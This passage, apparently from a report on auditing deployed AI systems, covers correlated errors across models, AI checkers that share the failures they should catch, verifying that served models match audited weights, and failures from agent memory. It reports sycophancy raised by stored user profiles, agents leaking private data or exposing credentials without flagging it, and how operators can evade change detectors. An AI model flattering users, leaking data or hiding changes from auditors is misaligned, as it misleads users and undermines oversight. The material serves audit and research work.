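Kim and colleagues measured how often language models make the same mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One covers 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

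The random baseline is probably too low, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others and two unrelated models could give the same one. The reason for a shared error matters little to an auditor choosing a backup, because the backup fails either way.

Simple agreement is also a poor measure when models are accurate. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

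κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here κ is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. On questions with three wrong options, the two 90%-accurate models would agree about 81.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agreed on 88%, κ would be about 0.36. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so it detects similarities that don't show in the final answers.

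Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. They also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. An auditor who uses an AI judge to grade answers should therefore check a sample of its grades against human ones.

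Much of this evidence comes from old models, but the pattern also appears in newer work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but this figure overstates how much the models' blind spots overlap. The models forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. Because the same outcome enters every model's error, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation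 of 1 without sharing any false belief about the world.

### Programs written by different coding agents

Researchers can count joint failures in software directly. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the idea with 27 programmers, who each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

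Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They made 69 attempts, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight attempts produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers ran these programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

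Most of the faulty programs had the same mistake. Part of the task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the agent system didn't reliably prevent this.

Voting still helped, cutting failures from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of its members were wrong on each one. Voting can remove errors that only one member makes, but not errors that most members share.

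*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this more broadly, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. An auditor can easily reuse its baseline. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, they should share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average. Two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should therefore share 1.2 failures on average, so 5 shared failures would be a warning that their failures are not independent.

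Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When one model had written all five, it gave only 24%. The failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and changing the style of prompt made almost no difference. A second copy of the coding assistant with different instructions is therefore a poor backup for the first.

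### Whether fine-tuned models keep the weaknesses of their base

Instances that keep learning all start from the same weights, so they may keep most of the original weaknesses even as they diverge. Their failures may therefore remain correlated.

*Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* offers some evidence.

 

Researchers in a 2025 study searched for meaningless strings of text that make a base model produce a chosen word. The strings still worked on models that other developers had fine-tuned from the same base for different subjects and languages. The researchers wanted to detect which models are related, but an attacker could use the same kind of inheritance. Their test shows that the effect is stronger than chance, but does not measure the share of weaknesses that survive fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues found that a Llama model that handles images and a related text-only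 model chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

Most of the danger remains even after instances diverge a fair amount. In the earlier example of a million instances, suppose fine-tuning replaces a fifth of each instance's weaknesses with new ones unique to that instance, while the remaining weaknesses still respond to the same triggers. The standard deviation falls from about 31,600 to about 28,300. Instances that keep learning can also acquire new weaknesses in common, for example if the same update rule reinforces the same bad habit in all of them, or if they read from a shared memory or train on one another's outputs.

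A theoretical result helps explain when separate training works. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the joint error of *k* models, meaning the probability that all of them get a particular case wrong. The models give yes-or-no answers, which simplifies the mathematics. If one model gets the case wrong with probability *q*, *k* models trained on separate data all get it wrong with probability *qᵏ*. With *q* = 0.1 and five models, that is 1 in 100,000.

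Separate data is expensive, so they ask what happens if a developer trains all *k* models on the same data and changes only the random choices made during training. This works if those random choices cause the errors. The condition is that, when the random choices stay the same, replacing the data with a fresh sample changes the answer to a given case with probability at most ρ. If *q* is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of data, the joint error is at most

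(2*q* + √ρ)ᵏ

With *q* = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and five models, the bound is about 0.24% and holds for at least 90% of datasets. This is much weaker than 1 in 100,000, but far below the 10% error of a single model.

Retraining can't help if the data lacks the necessary information. If one person in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual needs and a developer trains on data from 1,000 people, there is about a 37% chance that the data includes nobody from that group. Every model trained on that data may then fail the whole group. Tripling the data lowers the chance to 5%, and reaching 1% takes about 4.6 times the original amount. Cohen and colleagues prove that needing extra data in this way is unavoidable in the worst case. They also point out that if the blind spot is in a shared base model, redoing only the fine-tuning generally can't repair it.

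An auditor shouldn't assume that instances that keep learning fail independently just because they behave differently. The auditor can check this directly by collecting inputs that make the base model fail and running them on a sample of the fine-tuned instances. If 85 of 100 inputs still cause failures, the auditor has to cover the base model and the instances in a single analysis of what triggers failures.

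### Looking for triggers and testing bursts

Random tests are a poor way to find shared triggers, because an input that appears on one day in 500 will hardly ever be in a sample of ordinary requests. Auditors should instead start with events that would give many copies similar inputs, such as a major library release, a change of date format or an outage at a code-hosting service, and write tests for each. Edge cases should come first, since Nogueira and colleagues found more overlap on them. An auditor with access to the weights can also run an automated search for strings that cause failures.

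One copy is enough for this stage, but each input needs repeated runs because a copy may fail on it only some of the time. The auditor can multiply the failure rate by the number of copies the event would reach to estimate how many would fail. A library release that reaches 400,000 copies and makes 5% of them fail causes 20,000 failures at once. A rare setting that reaches 2,000 copies and always makes them fail causes only 2,000 failures, even though it would look far worse in an ordinary test report.

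A burst test needs the whole service, including the people who support it. The tester starts from normal traffic and replaces a growing share of it with the same unusual request until waiting times rise. The tester should pay particular attention to what an instance does while it waits, because a robotaxi that waits in a traffic lane, for example, blocks the road. If the coding assistant needs a person's approval before it deletes files, the tester should find out whether it waits, cancels or goes ahead when no approval comes for an hour.

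### Measuring joint error with a backup

Many operators have a second model check the first one's work or take over when it fails. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, shows how to test whether that second model adds much protection. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the first model makes a certain kind of error on task *x*, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the checker misses it. If the two are independent on any given task, the probability that an error gets past both is

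E[*b*(*x*)] E[*t*(*x*)] + Cov(*b*(*x*), *t*(*x*))

An operator who multiplies the first model's average error rate by the checker's average miss rate leaves out the covariance, which is positive when the same tasks are hard for both models. To estimate its effect, the auditor plants errors from an independent source and compares how often the checker misses them with how often it misses the first model's errors. If the checker misses 10% of the planted errors and 40% of the first model's, and the first model makes an error on 2% of tasks, then errors go undetected on 0.8% of tasks, four times the 0.2% expected from the planted errors.

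A checker bought from another company may still share the failures of the model it checks, because both companies may have trained on the same public code or fine-tuned the same base model. Ghanem suggests that conventional tools, such as programs that analyse code by fixed rules, can provide an independent check for the kinds of error they cover. He also acknowledges that nobody has yet measured how often models that write, defend and attack the same software fail together.

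The quickest way to test a backup that takes over from the main model is to run it on the main model's known failures. If the backup normally fails on 5% of tasks, and its failures are independent of the main model's, it should fail on about 10 of 200 such cases. If it fails on 80, the operator has much less protection than they would expect from the 5% rate. The auditor should also check that the backup can handle the traffic of a million copies switching to it at once.

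### Staged release and fallback

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small share of users first, so the other copies don't yet have its flaws. The chance of finding a failure depends on the size and length of the stage. If 1% of the million coding assistants get an update for a day and handle ten requests each, they handle 100,000 requests in total. A failure that occurs once in 10 million requests has about a 1% chance of appearing. A stage also can't reveal a failure whose trigger doesn't occur during it, so the operator should also test the new version on known triggers.

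The GPT-4o update shows that the choice of measurements matters as much as the number of users. An auditor should ask for a written list of the results that would stop a release, and ask whether anyone has the authority to stop one because a tester is uneasy. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

The auditor should also watch the operator carry out a rollback and time it. Late on the Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. It began restoring the old version of the model on the Monday, and the full rollback took about 24 hours. Waymo's fallback was to order its cars to pull over and park. It then returned them to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. This kind of fallback needs a working connection to the cars, which a disaster may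 also cut off.

### One repair for every copy

When identical copies share a flaw, a single fix can repair them all. OpenAI dealt with its sycophantic model by restoring one set of weights, without having to find out which users had received the model or examine each user's version separately. Waymo likewise responded to the blackout by updating the software across its whole fleet to give the cars more information about regional power cuts.

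Identical copies also make faults easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every decision comes from one algorithm. The same is true of bugs, because a developer who reproduces one user's failure can investigate it on any copy and test all later versions for it.

Repairing instances that keep learning is slower than repairing identical copies. A correction that works on the original weights may fail on an instance that has since changed, or may undo something useful it has learned, so the developer has to test the repair on the changed instances too. Testing a million learners for ten minutes each takes 19 years of computing time. The developer can run many of those tests in parallel, but still needs access to every instance and a plan for the ones where the repair fails. For identical copies, one ten-minute test is enough, though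 a mistake in the repair would affect every copy.

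## Checking that the running copies are the audited model

The audit of the coding assistant covers a million copies only if they all run the model the auditors tested. An operator can run a different model by accident, to save money or to deceive, and users usually can't tell. How well an auditor can check depends on access. Someone with a login to the production servers can compare files, while a customer can only send requests and study the answers.

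| Check | What the auditor needs | What can still differ after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | The files on the server | What the server loads, and how it runs it |
| Hardware attestation | Suitable chips and a cooperative operator | Anything outside the attested software |
| Recomputed outputs | A trusted copy of the weights and the random seeds | Requests outside the sample |
| Statistical comparison | Customer access and reference answers | Small changes, or changes to few requests |

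### Hashing the files

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, called a hash. Changing a single bit gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The auditor hashes the weights file during the audit, puts the result in the report, and later hashes the file on a production server. If the hashes match, the file on the server is identical to the audited one.

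A model's output also depends on other files, such as the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has therefore developed a signing format that lists the hash of every file in the bundle and puts one digital signature over the list. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first full version of the signing software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (April 2025). NVIDIA signs models this way just before it publishes them in its catalogue.

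A matching hash is evidence that the file on disk is the audited model, but the server may load a different file, or round the weights to fewer bits as it loads them (quantization, which saves memory and money). A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because a harmless change of file format changes the hash as much as a malicious change to the weights.

### Attesting what the server has loaded

Attestation applies the hash check to the running program as well as the files on disk. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including from the operator. The hardware hashes the software as it starts, and that software hashes the weights as it loads them. The chip signs the results with a key from its manufacturer. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with those in the audit report.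 The user then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment, which prevents the operator from attesting one server and answering from another.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how much attestation slowed a small Llama model on an NVIDIA H100 chip. Throughput fell by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, and by 15% with a single request. A busy commercial service is closer to the 64-request case, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Providers have to choose to offer attestation, and users need software they can inspect and a trustworthy list of approved hashes. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator.

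*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit in a trusted execution environment. The developer loads the model and the auditor loads the test code and data, so neither has to reveal secrets to the other. The hardware signs the scores, the parties publish them in a public registry, and users can later check that they are talking to the model that was audited. A prototype ran ordinary benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

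### Recomputing sampled outputs

An auditor with a trusted copy of the weights can also check whether the audited model would have produced some of the service's answers. The model chooses tokens using random numbers from a generator with a known starting number, the seed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the seed to make the answers almost fully predictable.

The provider logs the prompt, the answer and the seed. The verifier feeds the whole text through the trusted copy in one pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it. At each position the model gives every possible token *i* a score ℓ*ᵢ*. The verifier regenerates the random noise *gᵢ* from the seed and finds the token *v* with the highest value of ℓ*ᵢ* + *Tgᵢ*, where *T* is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. If the provider's token *c* is different, the verifier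 records how far it fell short:

(ℓ*ᵥ* + *Tgᵥ*) − (ℓ*c* + *Tgc*)

Averaging this gap over many tokens separates rounding noise from a real change. An honest provider's tokens matched the verifier's more than 98% of the time. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. It took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler saving, in which the provider stores the model's working memory of the conversation at 8-bit precision.

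Hardware differences limit how small a change the verifier can detect. For one of the three models, the verifier missed a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when it had to allow for legitimate differences between two types of NVIDIA chip, but detected it when it used the same set-up as the provider. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that compares compressed internal activations, the intermediate numbers in the calculation, and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. But a provider could write any text and compute matching activations afterwards, so this version checks the model but not how the words were chosen.

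A zero-knowledge proof could show mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without giving the verifier the weights, but producing one is far too slow at present. One system takes 803 seconds to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

### Comparing answers through the public interface

Customers and most outside auditors have only the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned their question into a standard statistical one. Let *P* be the distribution of answers from the reference model and *Q* the distribution from the service. The null hypothesis is that

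*P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*)

for every prompt *x* on the auditor's list and every possible answer *y*.

The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from both sources. For two answers to the same prompt, let *k* be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, is

E[*k*(*P*, *P*′)] + E[*k*(*Q*, *Q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*P*, *Q*)]

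Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service at 14, and one of each at 11. The statistic is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If the distributions were the same, it would be zero on average. To check whether 4 is surprisingly high, the auditor shuffles the labels "reference" and "service" among the answers a thousand times, recalculating the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 4 or more, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis that the distributions are the same.

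With 25 prompts, ten answers to each and 50 tokens per answer, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical quantized or watermarked model about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One was about as far from the real Llama model as GPT-3.5.

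A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because at that power an altered model passes about 23% of the time. Using three independent audits would reduce its chance of passing them all to about 1%, but would also raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to 14%.

Cai and colleagues later found that the same test detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. Against larger models, it did no better than chance when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the quantized version. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and answer them with the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test designed to avoid this by not relying on unusual prompts. It ranks the service's answer among many answers from the reference model. If the service is running that model, the ranks should be evenly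 spread over many prompts.

Resellers often substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a particular model), 11 failed a fingerprint test of model identity. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. On a safety test, some resold models were nearly twice as harmful as the official version and others were less harmful, so an auditor who tests through a reseller could overestimate or underestimate the official model's harmfulness.

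For agents, the auditor can compare actions as well as words. *AgentProv* (2026) records how often an agent picks each tool in a set of standard situations and uses the squared distance between two such records as its test statistic. For the coding assistant, a change in how often it runs a security scanner may matter more than a change in its phrasing.

### Watching for changes after the audit

If a developer doesn't release its weights, the auditor has no independent reference model. The auditor can still collect reference answers on the day of the audit and compare later answers with them. This has been expensive because the model can change on any day, so the auditor has to keep checking.

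*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap test for changes in a model served through an API. The test sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in reply along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate, so the method compares their averages over many requests. It detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Checking every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Over four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights and none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When they asked providers what had happened, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

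*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach reported. The method uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the first word of the answer. At temperature zero a model normally gives the most likely token every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of them. Sampling five such prompts three times each, every hour, detected changes well and cost $2.20 a year. In 23 days of monitoring 53 commercial endpoints, the method found 8 lasting changes. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had replaced an old model with an entirely different one under the same name.

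An auditor can't tell from these methods whether a change matters. A new type of chip can trigger an alert just as a new model can, so in practice the methods are useful for deciding when to question the operator and repeat the more expensive tests. A provider can also easily evade them by treating a prompt of just "x" as a special case.

### When the weights are right and the behaviour is wrong

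In late August 2025 many users complained that Claude had become worse. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in its infrastructure:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a different context length. At the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the choice of tokens. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.
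- A hidden bug in the compiler for those chips disrupted the step that picks out the likeliest tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic closed the case on September 17, according to its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025). A hash of the weights would have matched throughout the incident. Attestation wouldn't have caught the compiler bug either, because the server was running exactly the software Anthropic had installed. Recomputing answers on different hardware could have exposed both faults in token choice.

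The routing error also shows why a test from one account isn't enough. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, read here in an unofficial copy of Anthropic's report, the routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to stay there. A thousand requests in one session could all go well while one user in six was having trouble. If 16% of sessions are affected, an auditor needs 18 separate sessions for a 95% chance of hitting at least one affected session.

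Changes around the model can have similar effects. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three product changes in March and April 2026 that made Anthropic's coding tool worse, though the weights stayed the same. Each change affected different users at different times, which made the complaints hard to connect. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with an altered system prompt in three incidents in 2025. Its developer attributed two of them to rogue employees.

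Even a perfectly run service doesn't give repeatable answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the total. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order. The AI company Thinking Machines asked one model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

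With calculations designed to give the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a batch of work took 42 seconds with these calculations instead of 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips also affect answers, especially in reasoning models, where an early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

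*MarginGate* (2026) found that using a different batch size changed the next token 0.3% to 0.6% of the time in two Llama models. At a rate of 0.5%, about 63% of 200-token answers would differ somewhere if the changes were independent, so an auditor can't demand identical text. These differences are usually harmless for safety tests, because they tend to occur where two tokens are nearly tied and ordinary random sampling might have picked either. Still, they make the same-odds assumption behind pooling tests of copies only approximately true.

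An audit report should identify the weights and record the system prompt, numerical precision, sampling settings, inference software, types of chip and routing rules. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips, so an auditor who tests on only one hasn't tested what many users get.

### Verifying a chain of updates

All these checks test whether the model has stayed the same. If the operator intends the weights to change, every update changes the hash and sets off the change detectors, so the auditor has to check instead whether the model changed in the permitted way.

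The operator can record each update so that an auditor can check it later. Let *W*₀ be the audited weights. For update *t*, the operator logs the training data *Dₜ*, the code of the update rule *U* and the new weights *Wₜ*, and publishes

*rₜ* = hash(*rₜ*₋₁, *Dₜ*, *U*, *Wₜ*)

Each record includes the previous one, so the operator can't rewrite an old entry without changing all the later ones. The auditor confirms that the chain starts from *W*₀ and that *U* is the approved rule. But the operator could still have logged false data or invented the new weights. To find out, the auditor has to rerun the update from *Wₜ*₋₁ and check whether it produces *Wₜ*.

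*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes this kind of replay for ordinary training runs. The verifier picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. The report also warns that a developer might cheat by joining records from different runs, leaving out some of the data, or submitting "training" code that simply overwrites the weights with numbers hidden in the data. Approving the update rule in advance deals with the overwriting. Randomising the order of the data helps against some of the other methods, but it works poorly when training follows a planned order. It would also work poorly for an instance that keeps learning, because the user determines the order of its experience.

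Replaying only a sample of updates saves money but works poorly for instances that keep learning. An auditor who replays a random 5% of Composer's roughly 1,750 updates a year has a 5% chance of catching a single forged one. The operator would have to forge nearly 60 before the chance of detection reached 95%. But the operator may need only one forgery, because every later version builds on that update.

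Storage adds to the cost. For a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, a year of Composer's updates would take up 3.5 petabytes. Small adapters need much less space, but a million separate learners would each need their own chain. The logs would also contain users' code and conversations, which the operator may have no right to show an auditor.

A replay also may not give exactly the same weights. Thinking Machines notes that a common method for the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to adjust the weights, can add numbers in a different order on each run. A version that avoids this needs 40% more computation. Without it, the auditor has to accept small discrepancies, and a dishonest operator can try to hide a change among them.

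*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests replaying a small section of training in a data centre that both sides trust, so the verifier learns whether the weights match without seeing them. The paper estimates that this method is one to six years away and says it is unclear how well it would withstand a determined cheat. More than one training record may lead to the same weights, so even a successful replay might not prove which data the developer used.

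An operator could avoid much of the replay by running the update rule inside attested hardware, which would sign a statement that each new set of weights came from the old weights, the logged data and the approved code. The same hardware could rerun the safety tests before releasing the new version, which would extend the approach in *Attestable Audits*.

Those tests would still be necessary, because a correct chain is evidence of where the weights came from, not of what they do. If the coding assistant learns from genuine feedback to give way when programmers object, every hash will still match and every replay will still succeed. The auditor needs behavioural tests to discover the change, and can then use the chain to find the update that caused it.

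### Agreements between states or rival companies

Governments or companies that agree to limit AI development need similar checks, and have less reason to trust one another. The proposed checks don't assume that weights are fixed, because they are meant to verify training. But they are best suited to training that happens in declared runs, each of which produces an identifiable model.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers fitting AI chips with devices that can verify what the chips compute. Inspectors could then match every publicly available model to a reported training run. If they all match, no published model came from a hidden run. For Composer, inspectors would have to match every update. A million instances that each update daily would produce 365 million models a year to match, most of which would never be public.

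An agreement could exempt small updates, but then it should limit the total amount of training since the last full evaluation. If it limits only the size of each update, a developer can split a forbidden training run into many small, permitted updates.

The same proposal envisions agreements that require models to reach a certain score on safety evaluations. If a million instances each learned separately and updated daily, running 3,000 tests after every update would take 3 billion test requests a day, about 300 times the programmers' own traffic. An agreement covering such systems would have to rely on testing a sample of instances or on limiting what the update rule can change.

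Hardware checks also work only in data centres that have the required hardware. This is a bigger problem for small updates than for large training runs, which need thousands of chips in one place. A developer could train an approved model on an inspected site, copy the weights elsewhere, and continue training there on a few machines that no inspector knows about.

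## Auditing systems with fixed weights and growing memory

After six months of use, a million coding assistants may all still run the audited weights and pass every hash check, yet each has different notes in its memory. One has a note that its team logs every request in full, and another has a note that its team never logs personal data. If both teams ask for the same login page, they may get different code. An auditor has to do more than read the notes to find out how they affect each instance's behaviour.

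### How memory changes the answers

Usually the model saves short notes to memory while it works, or another program extracts them from the conversation. In a later session, the software searches memory for notes relevant to the request, or takes the most recent ones, and adds them to the context window. A model may also condense many notes into a summary for later sessions to use with or instead of the originals.

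Let *M* be the store and *r*(*x*, *M*) the text that the software retrieves for request *x*. The output then comes from

*p*(· | *x*, *r*(*x*, *M*))

Two instances with different memory stores still act as copies on any request for which the software retrieves the same text, or none. A test result about sorting algorithms may apply to nearly every instance, while one about logging applies only to instances with similar notes on logging. Results carry over less well between instances of the many assistants that put a profile of the user in front of every request.

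### What users can see and delete

Of the main products, ChatGPT has the memory that is hardest to inspect. OpenAI calls the memory summary a high-level view that may omit details. A "Sources" list under an answer can show which chats, files or emails contributed to the answer, but may not show every factor. Claude's users have been able to read and edit everything Claude remembers about them, topic by topic, since August 25, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026).

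GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant, stores preferences, which belong to one user, and facts about a repository (a project's shared code), which are available to everyone who uses Copilot's memory there. It stores each fact with citations to the lines of code that support it, and checks those lines before using the fact. Copilot deletes preferences and facts that go unused for 28 days.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | GitHub Copilot |
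|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Saved memories, and a summary drawn from chats, files and connected apps | Notes by topic | Facts about repositories, and users' preferences |
| Who shares it | Nobody beyond the user | Nobody beyond the user; each project has its own memory | Memory users of a repository share its facts |
| What people can read | A summary that may be incomplete | Every topic | Users can read their preferences; repository owners can read the facts |
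| What may remain after a deletion | Saved memories from a deleted chat | Notes from a deleted chat | Facts in a repository where an administrator has switched memory off |

The last entry comes from an off switch that GitHub (2026) added in May. The switch stops Copilot from reading or storing facts about a repository but doesn't delete those already stored. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, asking the agent to forget a record only downvotes it, and permanent deletion requires the settings page.

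Developers who build their own agents can get much better records of memory changes. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memory stores that appear to the agent as folders of text files. Every change creates a version that nobody can edit, so an auditor can see what changed, when, and in which session. By contrast, Anthropic doesn't log changes that members of an organisation make to their own memories in the Claude app.

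### Failures from ordinary use

An agent's memory can cause harm even if nobody attacks it. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose memory grew through ordinary office work. They first ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron. Violations increased over time both for the agent with memory and for one without, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. A rising count of failures over time is therefore not evidence that memory is the cause.

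To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers kept the tests the same and changed only the stored memory. They replayed the first 200 interactions, saved the memory, and ran 40 test requests on it without letting the tests write anything back. They repeated this after 400 interactions, 600, and so on. They also sent each test request to the same model with no memory. They counted a failure as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to a retrieved record.

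The researchers compared eight memory designs in two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 interactions each. Designs that searched widely through old records reached memory-induced failure rates of about 30–50%. One that favoured recent records often stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see, because the 40 test requests came from a pool of requests that at least one design had already failed in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests gave lower rates but the same upward trend. The trend also largely held when the researchers shuffled the interactions, so the content of the memory mattered more than its order.

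Some failures were leaks, where a reply to one person included a fact from someone else's file, and some came from outdated facts. The hardest to trace came from summaries. In one example, two emails that the agent was allowed to see listed severance payments of £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. The summary said that European staff received £15,000–£25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

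A second experiment used agents that could read files and run commands on a developer's computer. In each of 20 tasks, the agent had already saved a note describing a workflow that would expose passwords or keys. Al-Tawaha and colleagues varied only the amount of harmless text around the note, from none to 20,000 tokens of routine developer conversations. In all seven combinations of model and platform, exposures became more common as the text grew, and no agent ever flagged the problem. GPT-5.4's exposure rate levelled off at 10% on one platform but reached 30% on the other, so a result for a model doesn't carry over to another product that uses it.

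The researchers suggest two reasons. Safety instructions may lose influence as the context fills up, and frequent talk of configuration files may make credentials seem routine. An auditor could help separate these explanations by repeating the test with filler on an unrelated topic.

### Flattery from a remembered profile

Memory can also make an assistant agree too readily. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited them to endorse a doubtful claim. They sent each message once alone and once after a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average.

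In the controls, a profile of a different person had little effect, and 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and coding questions lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so extra text alone doesn't explain the rise. A matching profile made every model more agreeable, by anywhere from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profile's position also mattered, since it added only 3.87 points when those technical questions came between it and the message. An auditor should therefore put records where the product puts them, because pasting them next to the test question could exaggerate their effect.

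Those users were invented, but a study of real users found similar results. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without what the students had revealed. Memory profiles increased flattering agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Profiles made no significant difference to GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, but Llama became 25% more agreeable when it had the conversations themselves. A company that switches from storing conversations to storing profiles should therefore test the system again, even if the model is the same.

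### Records that someone has planted

Deliberate corruption needs separate tests because the defences differ. Checking who wrote a record may stop an outsider's false entry, but not the severance summary, which the system itself wrote from genuine emails.

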